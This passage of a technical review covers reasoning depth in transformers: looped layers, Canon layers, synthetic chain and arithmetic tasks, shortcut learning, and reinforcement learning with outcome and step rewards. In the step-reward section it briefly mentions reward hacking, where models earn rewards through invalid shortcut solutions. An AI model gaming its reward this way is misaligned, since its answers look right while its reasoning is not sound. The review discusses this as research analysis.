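The pattern is clearer on tasks that the models did learn. On the 32-hop problems, one layer looped six times scores 99.5%, almost the same as six separate layers. In a test of adding 32 three-digit numbers without written steps, one layer looped 12 times scores 99.6%, while two layers used once score 38.8%. Saunshi and colleagues also trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text, matching the depth of a 24-layer model with a billion weights. The looped models predicted the text worse than the 24-layer model but came much closer to it on reasoning tests.

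They also report a proof that a looped model can imitate T steps of written reasoning with T loops. A model that writes a solution is already looping through its layers, once for each token, but a written step passes on one token at a time, while a loop passes on the whole hidden state at every position. Writing out the backward search, the first limit above, would therefore add depth much as looping does, but more slowly and in a form that people can read.

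### Canon layers and the Depo task

Allen-Zhu's Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* explores a more efficient way to get more reasoning out of a fixed number of layers. It starts from a weakness of attention. Suppose a text contains "manatee 18" and later "manatee" again, and the model should predict 18. The first "manatee" comes before the number, so its hidden state can't include 18. A transformer normally uses one layer only to copy "manatee" to the next position, where 18 is, and a second layer to find that position.

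A Canon layer does this directly. It adds to each hidden state a weighted sum of itself and the three before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, each w is a vector of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Canon layers are named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. Allen-Zhu puts them in up to four places in each transformer layer, before and inside attention, and before and inside the step that processes each vector separately. In the smallest GPT-2, using all four adds less than 0.5% to the number of weights. Even with fixed random weights instead of learned ones, the layers gave a notable improvement.

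In a test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of 128. With a Canon layer or a second ordinary layer, a width of 16 was enough.

The main test is a synthetic task called Depo. The model reads a shuffled list of arrows in which every item points to exactly one other, then names the item a given number of steps after a starting item. For example, given A→D, C→A, D→B and B→C, the third item after C is B (C→A→D→B). The model must answer without writing out any steps. In one version, each item is one or two tokens long, a list has up to 375 arrows, and training includes questions of up to 8 steps. In the other, items are 5 to 7 tokens long, and questions go up to 16 steps. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studies looped transformers on the same kind of task.

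On the first version, ordinary transformers with rotary position encoding scored close to 0% even on 4-step questions. With Canon layers, they answered more than half of the 8-step questions correctly. On the second version, the ordinary models failed completely, while those with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 steps. The abstract reports a doubling of reasoning depth, and the body gives a range of two to four times.

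"Reasoning depth" here means the number of steps a model has learned to take after a fixed amount of training. Allen-Zhu says that the ordinary model could reach similar accuracy with unlimited data and training time, but that Canon layers get there much faster. Results on an easier version of Depo, with at most 4 steps, also depend heavily on the course of training. In the conference version of Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, 12-layer models without Canon layers answered 4-step questions about 375 items with 89% accuracy at a width of 512 and 33% at a width of 768. On lists of 225 items, the wider model did better, with 93% accuracy against 73%. A larger model can represent whatever a smaller one can, so these differences must come from learning.

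A Canon layer saves at most one attention layer, which can't account for a doubling. Allen-Zhu attributes the rest to how networks learn long chains. A model first learns to answer 1-step questions, then 2-step ones, and so on. He says that if researchers froze a model that had mastered three steps and trained new layers on top to learn the fourth, the new layers would fail, because the frozen layers keep only the information that 3-step questions need. The lower layers have to keep adjusting while the upper ones learn, and the adjustments have to reach earlier positions in the text as well as lower layers. Canon layers give these adjustments a short, direct route between neighbouring positions.

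Two findings fit this account. Putting Canon layers only in the first transformer layer, where they could join the pieces of a long name, recovers just a small part of the gain. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learn 1-step questions at nearly the same speed and differ only on questions that take two or more steps. Neither finding measures the corrections themselves, so the explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

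The gains also seem to carry over to ordinary text in models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, though Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* reports that even these models do barely better than guessing on simple two-step questions.

### A second test of depth against width

Depo has no branches, unlike the dependency graphs in iGSM. Another of Allen-Zhu's tasks, Brevo, is closer to iGSM without the English and arithmetic. The model reads a shuffled list of arrows that form a graph without cycles and must list everything a given item depends on. The list must start with the items that depend on nothing, so the model has to trace the graph back from the given item before it writes the first entry.

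The conference version of Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* gives accuracies on Brevo for ordinary transformers of four shapes, so it is a useful check on the iGSM result.

| Items in the graph | 8 layers, width 512 | 8 layers, width 768 | 12 layers, width 512 | 12 layers, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 41.9 | 64.5 | 88.6 | 91.9 |
| 90 | 57.7 | 24.8 | 71.1 | 79.1 |
| 110 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 39.9 | 53.2 |

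The 12-layer model with a width of 512 has about a third fewer weights in its layers than the 8-layer model with a width of 768, yet it is far more accurate at every graph size. This is good evidence for the finding that depth matters more than width when a model has to trace dependencies, although both come from the same research programme. It also suggests that the effect isn't specific to iGSM's sentences, and that for graphs much larger than iGSM's, adding layers keeps helping well past 8.

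Canon layers help here too. Allen-Zhu estimates that they let a model handle graphs about 30% larger, because accuracy on 90 items with Canon layers is similar to accuracy on 70 without them. That estimate seems high for the largest of the four shapes, which scores 92% on 70 items without Canon layers and 81% on 90 items with them. He also thinks the results suggest that Canon layers help particularly with deeper graphs. But for the same model on graphs of 110 items, Canon layers raise accuracy by slightly more percentage points on shallow questions, from 65% to 78% when the chain of dependencies is one level deep, compared with 42% to 52% when it is five levels deep.

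## Arithmetic in several steps without written work

A model that writes out its solution runs through all its layers again for every token. If it answers immediately, it must do the whole calculation inside those layers, helped only by what it worked out while reading the problem. In the manatee problem as the generator printed it, the sentence about salivary glands comes first and the sentence about manatees comes last. Before reading that last sentence, a model can determine only that there are 18 ilea. It then has to work out the other four quantities one after another in the few tokens before the answer.

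The ability to do several steps of arithmetic internally also matters for models that write out their work. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gives the example of a model that takes four internal steps for each of eight written steps, or 32 in total. Only the internal steps depend on the model's design.

### Training on answers alone

Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on iGSM using the medium recipe but removed every written solution, so the model learned to go straight from the question to the answer. It answered 87.6% of in-distribution problems correctly, but only 24.7% of problems with 15 operations. At 20 operations it scored 18.0%, compared with about 15% for a program that always answers 0.

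The average looks good because most test problems are short, as in the training data. The table gives Puduppully and colleagues' results by length. The normal model, which writes out its steps, scored at least 98% at every length up to 15.

| Operations | Problems in the mixed test | Correct without written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1,948 | 100 |
| 5 | 396 | 98.2 |
| 6 | 325 | 96.9 |
| 7 | 266 | 94.4 |
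| 8 | 259 | 84.6 |
| 9 | 240 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 194 | 58.2 |
| 11 | 182 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 127 | 40.9 |
| 13 | 91 | 20.9 |
| 14 | 55 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 13 | 24.7 (separate test of 4,096) |

More than half of the problems have five operations or fewer. If the test had the same number of problems at every length, the average would be about 71%.

The model hardly needs written steps for problems with up to seven operations. Its accuracy then falls quickly, to about 50% at ten or eleven operations. The model trained on other problems' solutions did worse, scoring 37% at ten operations.

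The 24.7% accuracy at 15 operations is clearly above the baseline, most likely because op counts all the operations in a problem, not the longest chain of them. A model can do two independent sums in the same layer, and some operations only copy a number, so some 15-operation problems need far fewer than 15 steps in sequence. Breaking down accuracy by the length of the longest chain would show how many dependent steps the model can manage, but Puduppully and colleagues don't do this.

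Extra tokens before the answer could also help without spelling out any steps, because they give the model more positions to compute in. Puduppully and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained with meaningless filler tokens did almost as well as models with written steps, on a task whose parts can be done in parallel. The filler didn't replace written steps that build on each other, and long iGSM problems require such steps.

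### Mental arithmetic with stored tables

To solve an iGSM problem, a model has to find the relevant sentences and do the arithmetic. Allen-Zhu's Mano task removes the search by giving the model a single expression in which every part matters. The model gives the result modulo 23 as a single token.

In the Mano task, each operator comes before its two inputs, so no brackets are needed. For example, "× + 13 20 − 15 2" means (13 + 20) × (15 − 2). Arithmetic is modulo 23, so the sum, 33, becomes 10, the difference is 13, and the product, 10 × 13 = 130, becomes 15. The model has to do all of this without writing down any steps. It also has to learn the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables for the 23 values from the training expressions, so Allen-Zhu classifies Mano as a test of manipulating stored knowledge.

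Each training expression has between 1 and L operations, with every length equally likely, and L is 10, 13 or 16. The test uses only the longest expressions. Allen-Zhu trained each model eight times, with four learning rates and two random seeds, and kept the best result. The table gives the percentages from the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*. By my rough calculation, a program that always answers 0 would score about 7%, since products are often 0.

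| Design | L | 8 layers, width 512 | 12 layers, width 512 | 8 layers, width 768 | 12 layers, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Llama) | 10 | 55.3 | 47.8 | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| | 13 | 8.2 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 36.7 |
| | 16 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 32.6 |
| Gated linear attention | 10 | 59.8 | 56.0 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| | 13 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 69.5 | 44.4 |
| | 16 | 16.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| Mamba2 | 10 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
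| | 13 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| | 16 | 74.4 | 90.1 | 72.3 | 87.4 |

Gated linear attention and Mamba2 replace the transformer's lookup over all earlier positions with a running summary of fixed size. Allen-Zhu matched these models to the transformers by number of weights.

The transformers do badly on long expressions, and the smallest do no better than the program that always answers zero. Mamba2 gets most of the same expressions right at a similar size, so the transformers' low scores don't show a general limit on what networks this small can do without writing out steps.

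*Physics of Language Models* traces most of Mamba2's advantage to a built-in step that mixes neighboring positions, much as a Canon layer does. Without that step, Mamba2 performs about as well as gated linear attention. Adding Canon layers to the transformer lets it handle expressions about 30% longer, so it does about as well at L = 13 as it otherwise does at L = 10. Judging by the table, it would still be far behind Mamba2.

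According to the caption of the figure with these results, gated linear attention performs poorly on everything except storing facts, but it beats the transformer in ten of the twelve comparisons on Mano.

Depth also matters less here than it did for tracing dependencies. The transformer with 8 layers and a width of 768 beats the one with 12 layers and a width of 512 at all three lengths, the reverse of the Brevo result. Wider layers may help store the arithmetic tables, though the scores are noisy. Allen-Zhu notes that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones even with eight runs each. He attributes this to staged learning, as on Depo, because chance partly determines when a model starts learning longer expressions.

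As on Depo, a low score means that a model learns slowly under a fixed training budget, not that it can't learn the task. The budget is fairly large, though. At L = 16, a model trains on about 7 billion tokens, which I estimate to be about 300 million expressions, including about 20 million with the full 16 operations.

### Keeping a running value

A correct answer without written steps doesn't reveal how the model got it. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied how a model reaches such answers, using the same 12-layer GPT-2 with rotary position encoding as the iGSM experiments.

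The problems are chains of equations modulo 23 that use only addition and subtraction, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, followed by a request for c. Each equation after the first uses the previous variable and one new number. The training set has 25,000 calculation templates for each length from two to five steps, plus every possible one-step calculation. Each template appears with two different sets of variable names. With only one set of names, the model failed even on its own training templates when the names changed.

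The first model always received the equations in the order of calculation. Without writing anything before the answer, it solved 100% of new problems of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

To find out how, Lin and colleagues copied hidden states from the run on a slightly altered problem into the run on the original, a method called activation patching. They measured the patching effect (PE) by the drop in the model's score for the right answer r:

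PE = (score of r in the normal run − score of r in the patched run) / score of r in the normal run

A large effect means the model uses the information at that place. When the first number was changed, the effect appeared at the end of each equation in turn, in later layers for later equations. This would be expected if the model finishes one step, stores the result and uses it in the next.

A second comparison tested whether the stored information was the intermediate value. If the original is a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5, then d is 15. Changing it to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 leaves d at 15, while changing it to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4 makes d 9. From the third equation on, patching had little effect when d stayed the same and a larger effect when it changed, so by then the effect depended on the value of d rather than the numbers used to compute it.

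They also limited how far back each token could attend. When attention covered only the current six-token equation, the model lost the ability completely. Accuracy recovered quickly once attention reached the result of the previous equation.

This is stronger evidence than the iGSM probes provide, because the researchers changed the hidden states and saw the output change. But the task is much easier than iGSM, because when the equations are in order, the model never has to read a variable's name. The variable is always the result of the previous equation.

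### Adding up the numbers instead

Lin and colleagues then shuffled the equations, as iGSM shuffles its sentences, and trained another model on them. With the equations in random order, it answered all two-step problems correctly but only 83% of three-step, 53% of four-step and 37% of five-step problems. Testing it on equations in the order of calculation hardly helped, raising its accuracy on five-step problems to only 43%. A model that calculated step by step would probably benefit more from that order.

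The errors are consistent with a shortcut in which a model adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them. In the example above, this gives the correct value of c, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without finding a or b, and the order of the equations makes no difference. The shortcut fails when a variable comes after a minus sign. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, then b is −5, or 18 modulo 23, and c is 22, but the shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15.

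Each equation of this kind reverses the sign of every number before it in the calculation. To get the signs right, a model has to determine the order of the equations in the chain, which in a shuffled problem requires following the names. The table shows the accuracy of the model trained on shuffled equations, by the number of equations that subtract a variable. Each percentage is based on 100 problems, and a random guess is right about 4% of the time.

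| Steps | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 73 | 26 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 23 | 8 | 8 | – |
| 5 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The five-step results fit the shortcut closely. The model was nearly always right when adding up the numbers gave the correct answer, and about as accurate as guessing when it didn't. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations varied only slightly on the same kind of test, even with seven-step problems.

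This test and the patching experiments rule out different explanations. In an ordered problem with no subtracted variables, a running total of signed numbers equals the intermediate value, so patching can't distinguish a model that adds up numbers from one that calculates each variable. Problems with subtracted variables can separate the two, because a step-by-step model only has to flip the sign of the value it has stored.

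Lin and colleagues conclude that the shuffled model relies on shortcuts. That seems right for five-step problems, but on shorter ones the model does more than add up the numbers. About a quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so this shortcut alone would solve about 58% of three-step problems. The model solves 83%. It seems to handle one or two of these subtractions properly and to just add the numbers when the chain gets longer. Patching experiments on a larger pretrained GPT-2 also show some use of the variables. On three-step problems, the variable's position affected the answer only when the variable followed a minus sign, which is where its value is needed.

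Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in models from 2024 that were trained on internet text. When GPT-4o was told to answer directly, its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as the number of subtracted variables rose from zero to two.

### How much data the skill takes

The shuffled model might fail because it can't learn the procedure, or because it had too few examples of the hard cases. Only about one in 256 five-step templates subtracts a variable in all four places where it could, which would be fewer than 100 of the 25,000.

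Lin and colleagues trained on more templates, starting from a pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 because it outperformed the models they trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy on five-step problems with the equations in random order.

| Model and five-step training templates | None subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 25,000 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Pretrained, 25,000 | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
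| Pretrained, 50,000 | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| Pretrained, 500,000 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |

They conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw, because the model still fails on more than half of the hardest problems. But accuracy on those problems rose from 8% to 44%, with no sign of leveling off, and the largest training set had only about 2,000 templates of that kind. It seems more likely that the model needs a great deal of data to learn the skill than that it can't learn it.

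The shuffled order seems to be why this is so hard to learn. The model trained on ordered equations learned to handle four subtracted variables with just as few templates containing them.

Variety in the training examples matters more than their number. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues included every possible order of the equations for each template, which raised the training set from 850,000 examples to 7.6 million. The model soon overfitted, and its results on new problems barely improved. The extra examples repeated the same calculations, so the model could do well in training by memorizing them.

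The iGSM model trained on answers alone fits this explanation. It also reads its facts in shuffled order, and it gets 98% of five-operation problems right. Adding up the numbers wouldn't explain this score, since many iGSM problems involve multiplication. The model trained on at least 51 million sequences of newly generated problems, while Lin and colleagues used a fixed set of 850,000 examples. The comparison is loose, because iGSM counts copying a value as an operation, so a five-operation problem may contain only three calculations.

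*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) summarizes similar findings about chains of facts. In several studies, a model needed training questions that combined the facts, as well as training on the separate facts. Other work found that models began to generalize only long after they had fitted their training examples, a phenomenon called grokking.

The mix of problem lengths also matters because models learn long chains in stages. According to *Physics of Language Models*, a model that sees one-step and three-step questions but no two-step ones may learn three-step questions only after very long training, and unpredictably. iGSM includes problems of every length but very few at its upper limit, whereas one in sixteen expressions in Mano's hardest range has the maximum length.

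More training on long problems might therefore raise the 24.7% accuracy. A researcher could retrain the answer-only model with all lengths equally common, then double the training and see whether accuracy at 15 operations keeps rising. If it levelled off well below 100%, the next test would be to add layers, since the model may have too few to carry out all the steps.

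## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Every model trained on iGSM so far learned by predicting the next token of solutions that a program had written. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring solutions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Researchers usually do this after pretraining, because a model with random weights would almost never write a solution that scores well.

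### How a score changes the model

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each solution with the model's other solutions to the same problem. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, analyze what this does to a habit that appears in only some of the solutions. Suppose the model writes G solutions and n of them succeed. If the habit appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, the push towards it is proportional to

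k₊ × (G − n) − k₋ × n

For example, suppose a model makes six attempts at the manatee problem and two of them succeed. Each success that contains a habit adds 4 to the habit's score, and each failure that contains it subtracts 2. A habit that appears in both successes and one failure scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6, so it becomes more common. A habit that appears in one success and three failures scores 1 × 4 − 3 × 2 = −2, so it becomes rarer even though it was part of a correct solution.

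The result is zero if all six attempts succeed or all six fail, so the model learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the steps. For example, the manatee solution that adds manatees to ilea instead of glands to ilea would get the full outcome reward but a lower process reward, because one of its five steps uses the wrong input.

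The published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5 mainly use outcome rewards, which would reinforce an invalid solution as strongly as a valid one if both reach the correct answer. Puduppully and colleagues found that nearly a third of correct answers on the longest problems came from invalid solutions.

### One attempt or 128

Researchers often measure the effect of reinforcement learning with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

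pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (its pass@128). Test scores average these chances over many problems, so two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at pass@128. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures, while a model that solves every problem half the time scores 50% on pass@1 and almost 100% on pass@128.

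If reinforcement learning raises only pass@1, it has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If it also raises pass@128, the model now solves problems that it previously couldn't solve within 128 attempts. Studies of models trained on internet text have reported both results. Because the pretraining text is unknown, researchers can't easily tell whether reinforcement learning taught a skill or brought out one the model already had.

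Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, warns that a model can reach a high pass@k by luck when few answers are possible. This would be a serious problem for iGSM, where a program that guessed at random among the 23 possible answers would have a pass@128 of 99.7%.

### A model with a known history

Zhang and colleagues tried to resolve the puzzle by generating the training data for every stage. Their model has the Qwen2.5 design, with about 100 million weights in 12 layers. They pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of problems with an op of 2 to 10, half of them with an op of 8 to 10. Their op counts arrows, so it doesn't match iGSM's. The data sets for pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning have no problems in common, though the same calculation can appear in more than one.

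Their scoring program turns each written solution back into a dependency graph and compares it with the true one. A solution counts as correct only if it defines every quantity in the true graph, uses the right inputs for each, gets each value right, and reaches the right final answer. Extra steps are not penalized. Because the program also checks values, it would reject the solution that swapped the bone counts of crocodiles and lizards, which passes the iGSM checker.

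After pretraining, the model can solve, within 128 attempts, nearly every problem that takes 2 to 10 operations, some that take 11 to 14, and almost none that take 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then train it with GRPO on about 200,000 samples, rewarding only the final answer, and vary the difficulty of these samples.

### The right difficulty for reinforcement learning

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model practiced on. Practicing on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest reported gain is 42 points.

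Average reward rose during training on problems with an op of 9 to 12 or 11 to 14, but stayed flat at 7 to 10 (the paper's list of recipes gives 8 to 10) and at 17 to 20. The GRPO formula explains why: when nearly all attempts succeed, as on the easiest problems, or nearly all fail, as on the hardest, there is little difference in reward for the algorithm to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves at least once in many attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. This is sensible, but it requires sampling many solutions to every candidate problem before training starts.

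The gain on the longest problems may be smaller than 42 points. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the practice problems at an op of 11 to 14 and varied how many of the harder problems the model had seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when these made up 20% of the pretraining data, raising pass@128 on problems with an op of 15 to 20 by a little over 22 points. With more of them, the final model was better, but less of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. One of the pretraining mixtures matches the main experiment's, so the 42-point gain was probably measured on problems of the length the model practiced on.

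### A new story around the same calculation

Zhang and colleagues tested how much exposure to a new story a model needs by pretraining models mostly on zoo problems with an op of 2 to 20 and adding small amounts of school problems. In most of these experiments, the school problems all had an op of 2.

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
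|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with op 2 | 50% | Almost no transfer |
| 1% with op 2 | 50% | Strong gains, even at op 20 |
| 1% with op 2 | 0% to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1% with op 2 | 10% | pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1% with op 2 to 20 | 0% | Substantial transfer |

A small amount of exposure helps a lot, but reinforcement learning can't make up for having none. One percent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, which is still a lot of text about schools. The last row shows that a tenth of that can be enough if it includes long problems as well as short ones, so the 1% threshold depends on what the examples contain.

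This is probably because the school story has its own vocabulary and hierarchy. A short worked solution shows that elementary schools and medical schools both count towards a city's total. The model can learn this from a reward for the final answer only if it first guesses the right steps, which it almost never does for words it has hardly seen.

Practice on school problems also didn't harm the model's performance on zoo problems, even when all the practice problems were about schools.

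Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the model creates new reasoning structures, but their evidence supports this less well. They compared the graphs of the model's correct school solutions with those of zoo problems, and found that short solutions closely resembled zoo graphs while longer ones were less similar. However, a solution counts as correct only if its graph matches the problem's graph. Longer problems have many more possible graphs, so their correct solutions would resemble zoo graphs less whatever the model had learned.

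### Mid-training at equal compute

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still learns by predicting the next token of worked solutions, but from a narrower set of problems closer to those it will see in reinforcement learning. Here 80% of the mid-training data has an op of 11 to 14, and the rest comes from the pretraining range to keep the model from forgetting those problems. Reinforcement learning uses the same mix.

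To compare the two fairly, Zhang and colleagues convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens. Reading one token forwards through the model costs one unit of computation, and the backward pass that adjusts the weights costs two, so ordinary training costs three units per token. GRPO costs five, because the model first has to write the token, a frozen reference copy has to read it, and only then does the training step take place. With N problems, r attempts at each and L tokens per attempt, the equivalent number of tokens is

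T = (5/3) × N × r × L

In this setup, r is 6 and L is 2,048, so the formula treats 100 rounds of 1,024 problems as using the same computation as 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training. It assumes every attempt reaches the maximum length. Real problems are probably shorter, in which case reinforcement learning gets less computation than the comparison assumes.

On problems with an op of 11 to 14, which both stages train on, spending 80% of the training budget on mid-training and 20% on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. On problems with an op of 15 to 20, which neither stage trains on, the best split was 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement learning. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on these longer problems.

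That advantage doesn't hold for every budget and measure. With a budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. The main text also compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, which by the formula is twice as much computation. The appendix uses matching budgets, so it is the better guide. Its results suggest that mid-training saves computation when the budget is small, but that a model with enough practice can find solutions to the longest problems without mid-training.

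The comparison also leaves out how hard the data is to get. Mid-training needs a complete worked solution to every problem, while outcome rewards need only the answers. The generator produces both automatically, but outside a synthetic setting, worked solutions to problems at the edge of a model's ability are usually much harder to get.

### What step rewards change

For the last of their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of reward:

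R = α × (outcome reward) + (1 − α) × (process reward)

The process reward is the share of quantities in the true graph that the solution gets right. With α = 0.2, the manatee solution with one wrong input would receive 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, compared with 1 for a fully valid solution. Under a stricter version, which rewards the answer only if every step is right, it would receive 0.

The mixture with α = 0.2 and the strict version both did better than the outcome reward alone. On problems with an op of 15 to 20, pass@1 rose by 4–5%, and the models made fewer structural errors in their solutions.

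The improvement is plausible but small. The test counts an attempt as correct only if every step is right, which is what the process reward trains. Two iGSM models pretrained with the same recipe differed by more than ten points on long problems, so confirming a gain this small would require repeated runs. The researchers interpret the result as less reward hacking, meaning the model earns fewer rewards through shortcuts. Counting how many correct answers had invalid steps under each reward would test that more directly.

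Step rewards also depend on having the true graph. For ordinary math problems, a person or another model would have to judge the steps.

### A theorem about easy problems

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, released in January 2026, explains mathematically how a reward for the answer alone can teach a step-by-step procedure. Its task is simpler than word problems. The input lists the arrows linking the items in two separate chains of n items each and names a starting item, and the model has to find the last item in the same chain. The model writes one item at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if that end is correct.

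Assuming a widely believed conjecture about the power of shallow circuits, a transformer with any fixed number of layers can't solve this task for all chain lengths if it has to answer immediately. But a single layer is enough if the model writes out its steps. The most efficient solution is to follow the arrows one item at a time. A model could also wander back and forth on the right chain until it happened to reach the end, and earn the same reward.

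The main theorem assumes that a fixed share of training problems starts within a few steps of the end. As training continues, the model becomes almost certain to take a correct step forwards at every point, so the procedure works from any starting point, including ones further from the end than any in the training data. The training time needed grows with the square of the chain length and in inverse proportion to the share of short problems. A companion theorem assumes that every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. The model then hardly changes from its initial state unless training lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

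The proof depends on what happens when the model jumps off its path. After a jump, it is equally likely to end up at either end, so the chance of a reward is

S = (1 − h) × S₀ + ½ × h

where h is the probability of at least one jump and S₀ is the chance of success without any.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of jumping at every step and otherwise moves forwards. It gets the right answer 75.6% of the time when it starts 3 steps from the end, and 50.6% of the time when it starts 20 steps away. If training reduced the chance of a jump to 19%, success would rise by about one percentage point at 3 steps, but only about a sixth of a point at 20 steps and less than a thousandth of a point at 50. On long problems, a slightly better model earns almost the same reward as a slightly worse one, so the reward gives training almost no signal.

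The theorems need strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer with a simplified form of attention, and training adjusts only the part that determines where it attends. Training follows an idealized, smooth path with no sampling noise. The model must already be more likely to step forwards than backwards, so the theorem is about strengthening a weak tendency, not creating one. The proof of the positive result also requires training data with no problems of intermediate length, which the researchers think is an artifact of their method.

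They dropped most of these assumptions in small experiments. With chains of 12 items, a model trained only on problems of up to 4 steps solved every test problem of up to 11 steps by moving directly along the chain.

### Testing the condition on word problems

The researchers then tested the data condition on Zhang and colleagues' word problems, using the same model design, pretraining recipe and GRPO settings. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, they tested each model on 197 problems with an op of 20. The table gives the share of these problems that each model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

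| Op of the practice problems | Correct at op 20 (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 only | 43.2 |
| 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 48.2 |
| 10, 13, 17 and 20 | 80.2 |
| 10 to 17 | 78.7 |
| 10 to 20 | 84.8 |

The model that practiced only on op 20 problems did worst on op 20, far worse than a model that never practiced on anything longer than op 17. The models in the second and third rows both practiced on four different lengths and spent a quarter of their practice on op 20, so the large difference between them comes from the easier problems and not from greater variety. The six-point difference between the last two rows amounts to 12 problems and could be chance.

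These percentages are harder to interpret than Zhang and colleagues' because they count only the final answer. With 128 attempts, some correct answers may be lucky, especially if answers are often small whole numbers, and the comparison doesn't include the model's score before reinforcement learning. The model that scored 43.2% may therefore have learned a little from practice on the hardest problems, or nothing at all. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points between models on the same test.

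The paper reports the same pattern when it applies reinforcement learning to two internet-trained models on a different task.

### Where the two studies agree

Both studies find that practicing only on very hard problems does little, while practicing on moderately hard ones helps with harder ones. Their terms make the findings sound more different than they are. The examples that *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* calls simple start at an op of 10 in the word-problem test, the top of the pretraining range, so they would be near the edge of competence in Zhang and colleagues' terms.

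The studies seem to disagree about whether practicing on only easy problems is enough. According to the theorem, a training set of only short problems should be enough, and the chain experiment confirms this. But the researchers note in a footnote that on the other tasks, training on only very simple examples also fails, and Zhang and colleagues saw no rise in reward when the model practiced on problems within its pretraining range.

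The difference probably comes from how well each model does before reinforcement learning. In the chain task, the untrained model makes mistakes even on short problems, so every correction it learns there also helps on long ones. The word-problem model has already mastered short problems in pretraining, so most of its attempts at them earn the same reward and GRPO gets little training signal. Long word problems may also require skills that short ones don't, such as choosing among many quantities that are ready to compute. The two studies suggest that practice problems should be as easy as possible while still producing some failures, but neither gives a way to predict that difficulty without testing the model.

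The two studies also don't settle whether an outcome reward makes the written steps less valid. Zhang and colleagues measured this only on their own problems and found a modest effect, and the word-problem test in the other study did not check the steps.

### New skills, or rare ones made common

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@128 without creating a new skill. If a model's chance of success on a problem is 0.01% per attempt, its pass@128 is only 1.3%. Raising that chance to 1% increases pass@128 to 72%, though the model could already write a correct solution. As Qu points out, no finite number of samples can distinguish a solution with zero probability from one with a very small probability. A transformer normally gives every possible text some probability, so the difference between a new skill and a rare one is a matter of degree.

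Abdulsalam and colleagues increased the number of attempts further on a different invented task. They pretrained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. Harder problems take more than 256 tokens when the rules are applied one at a time, so the model has to find shorter solutions.

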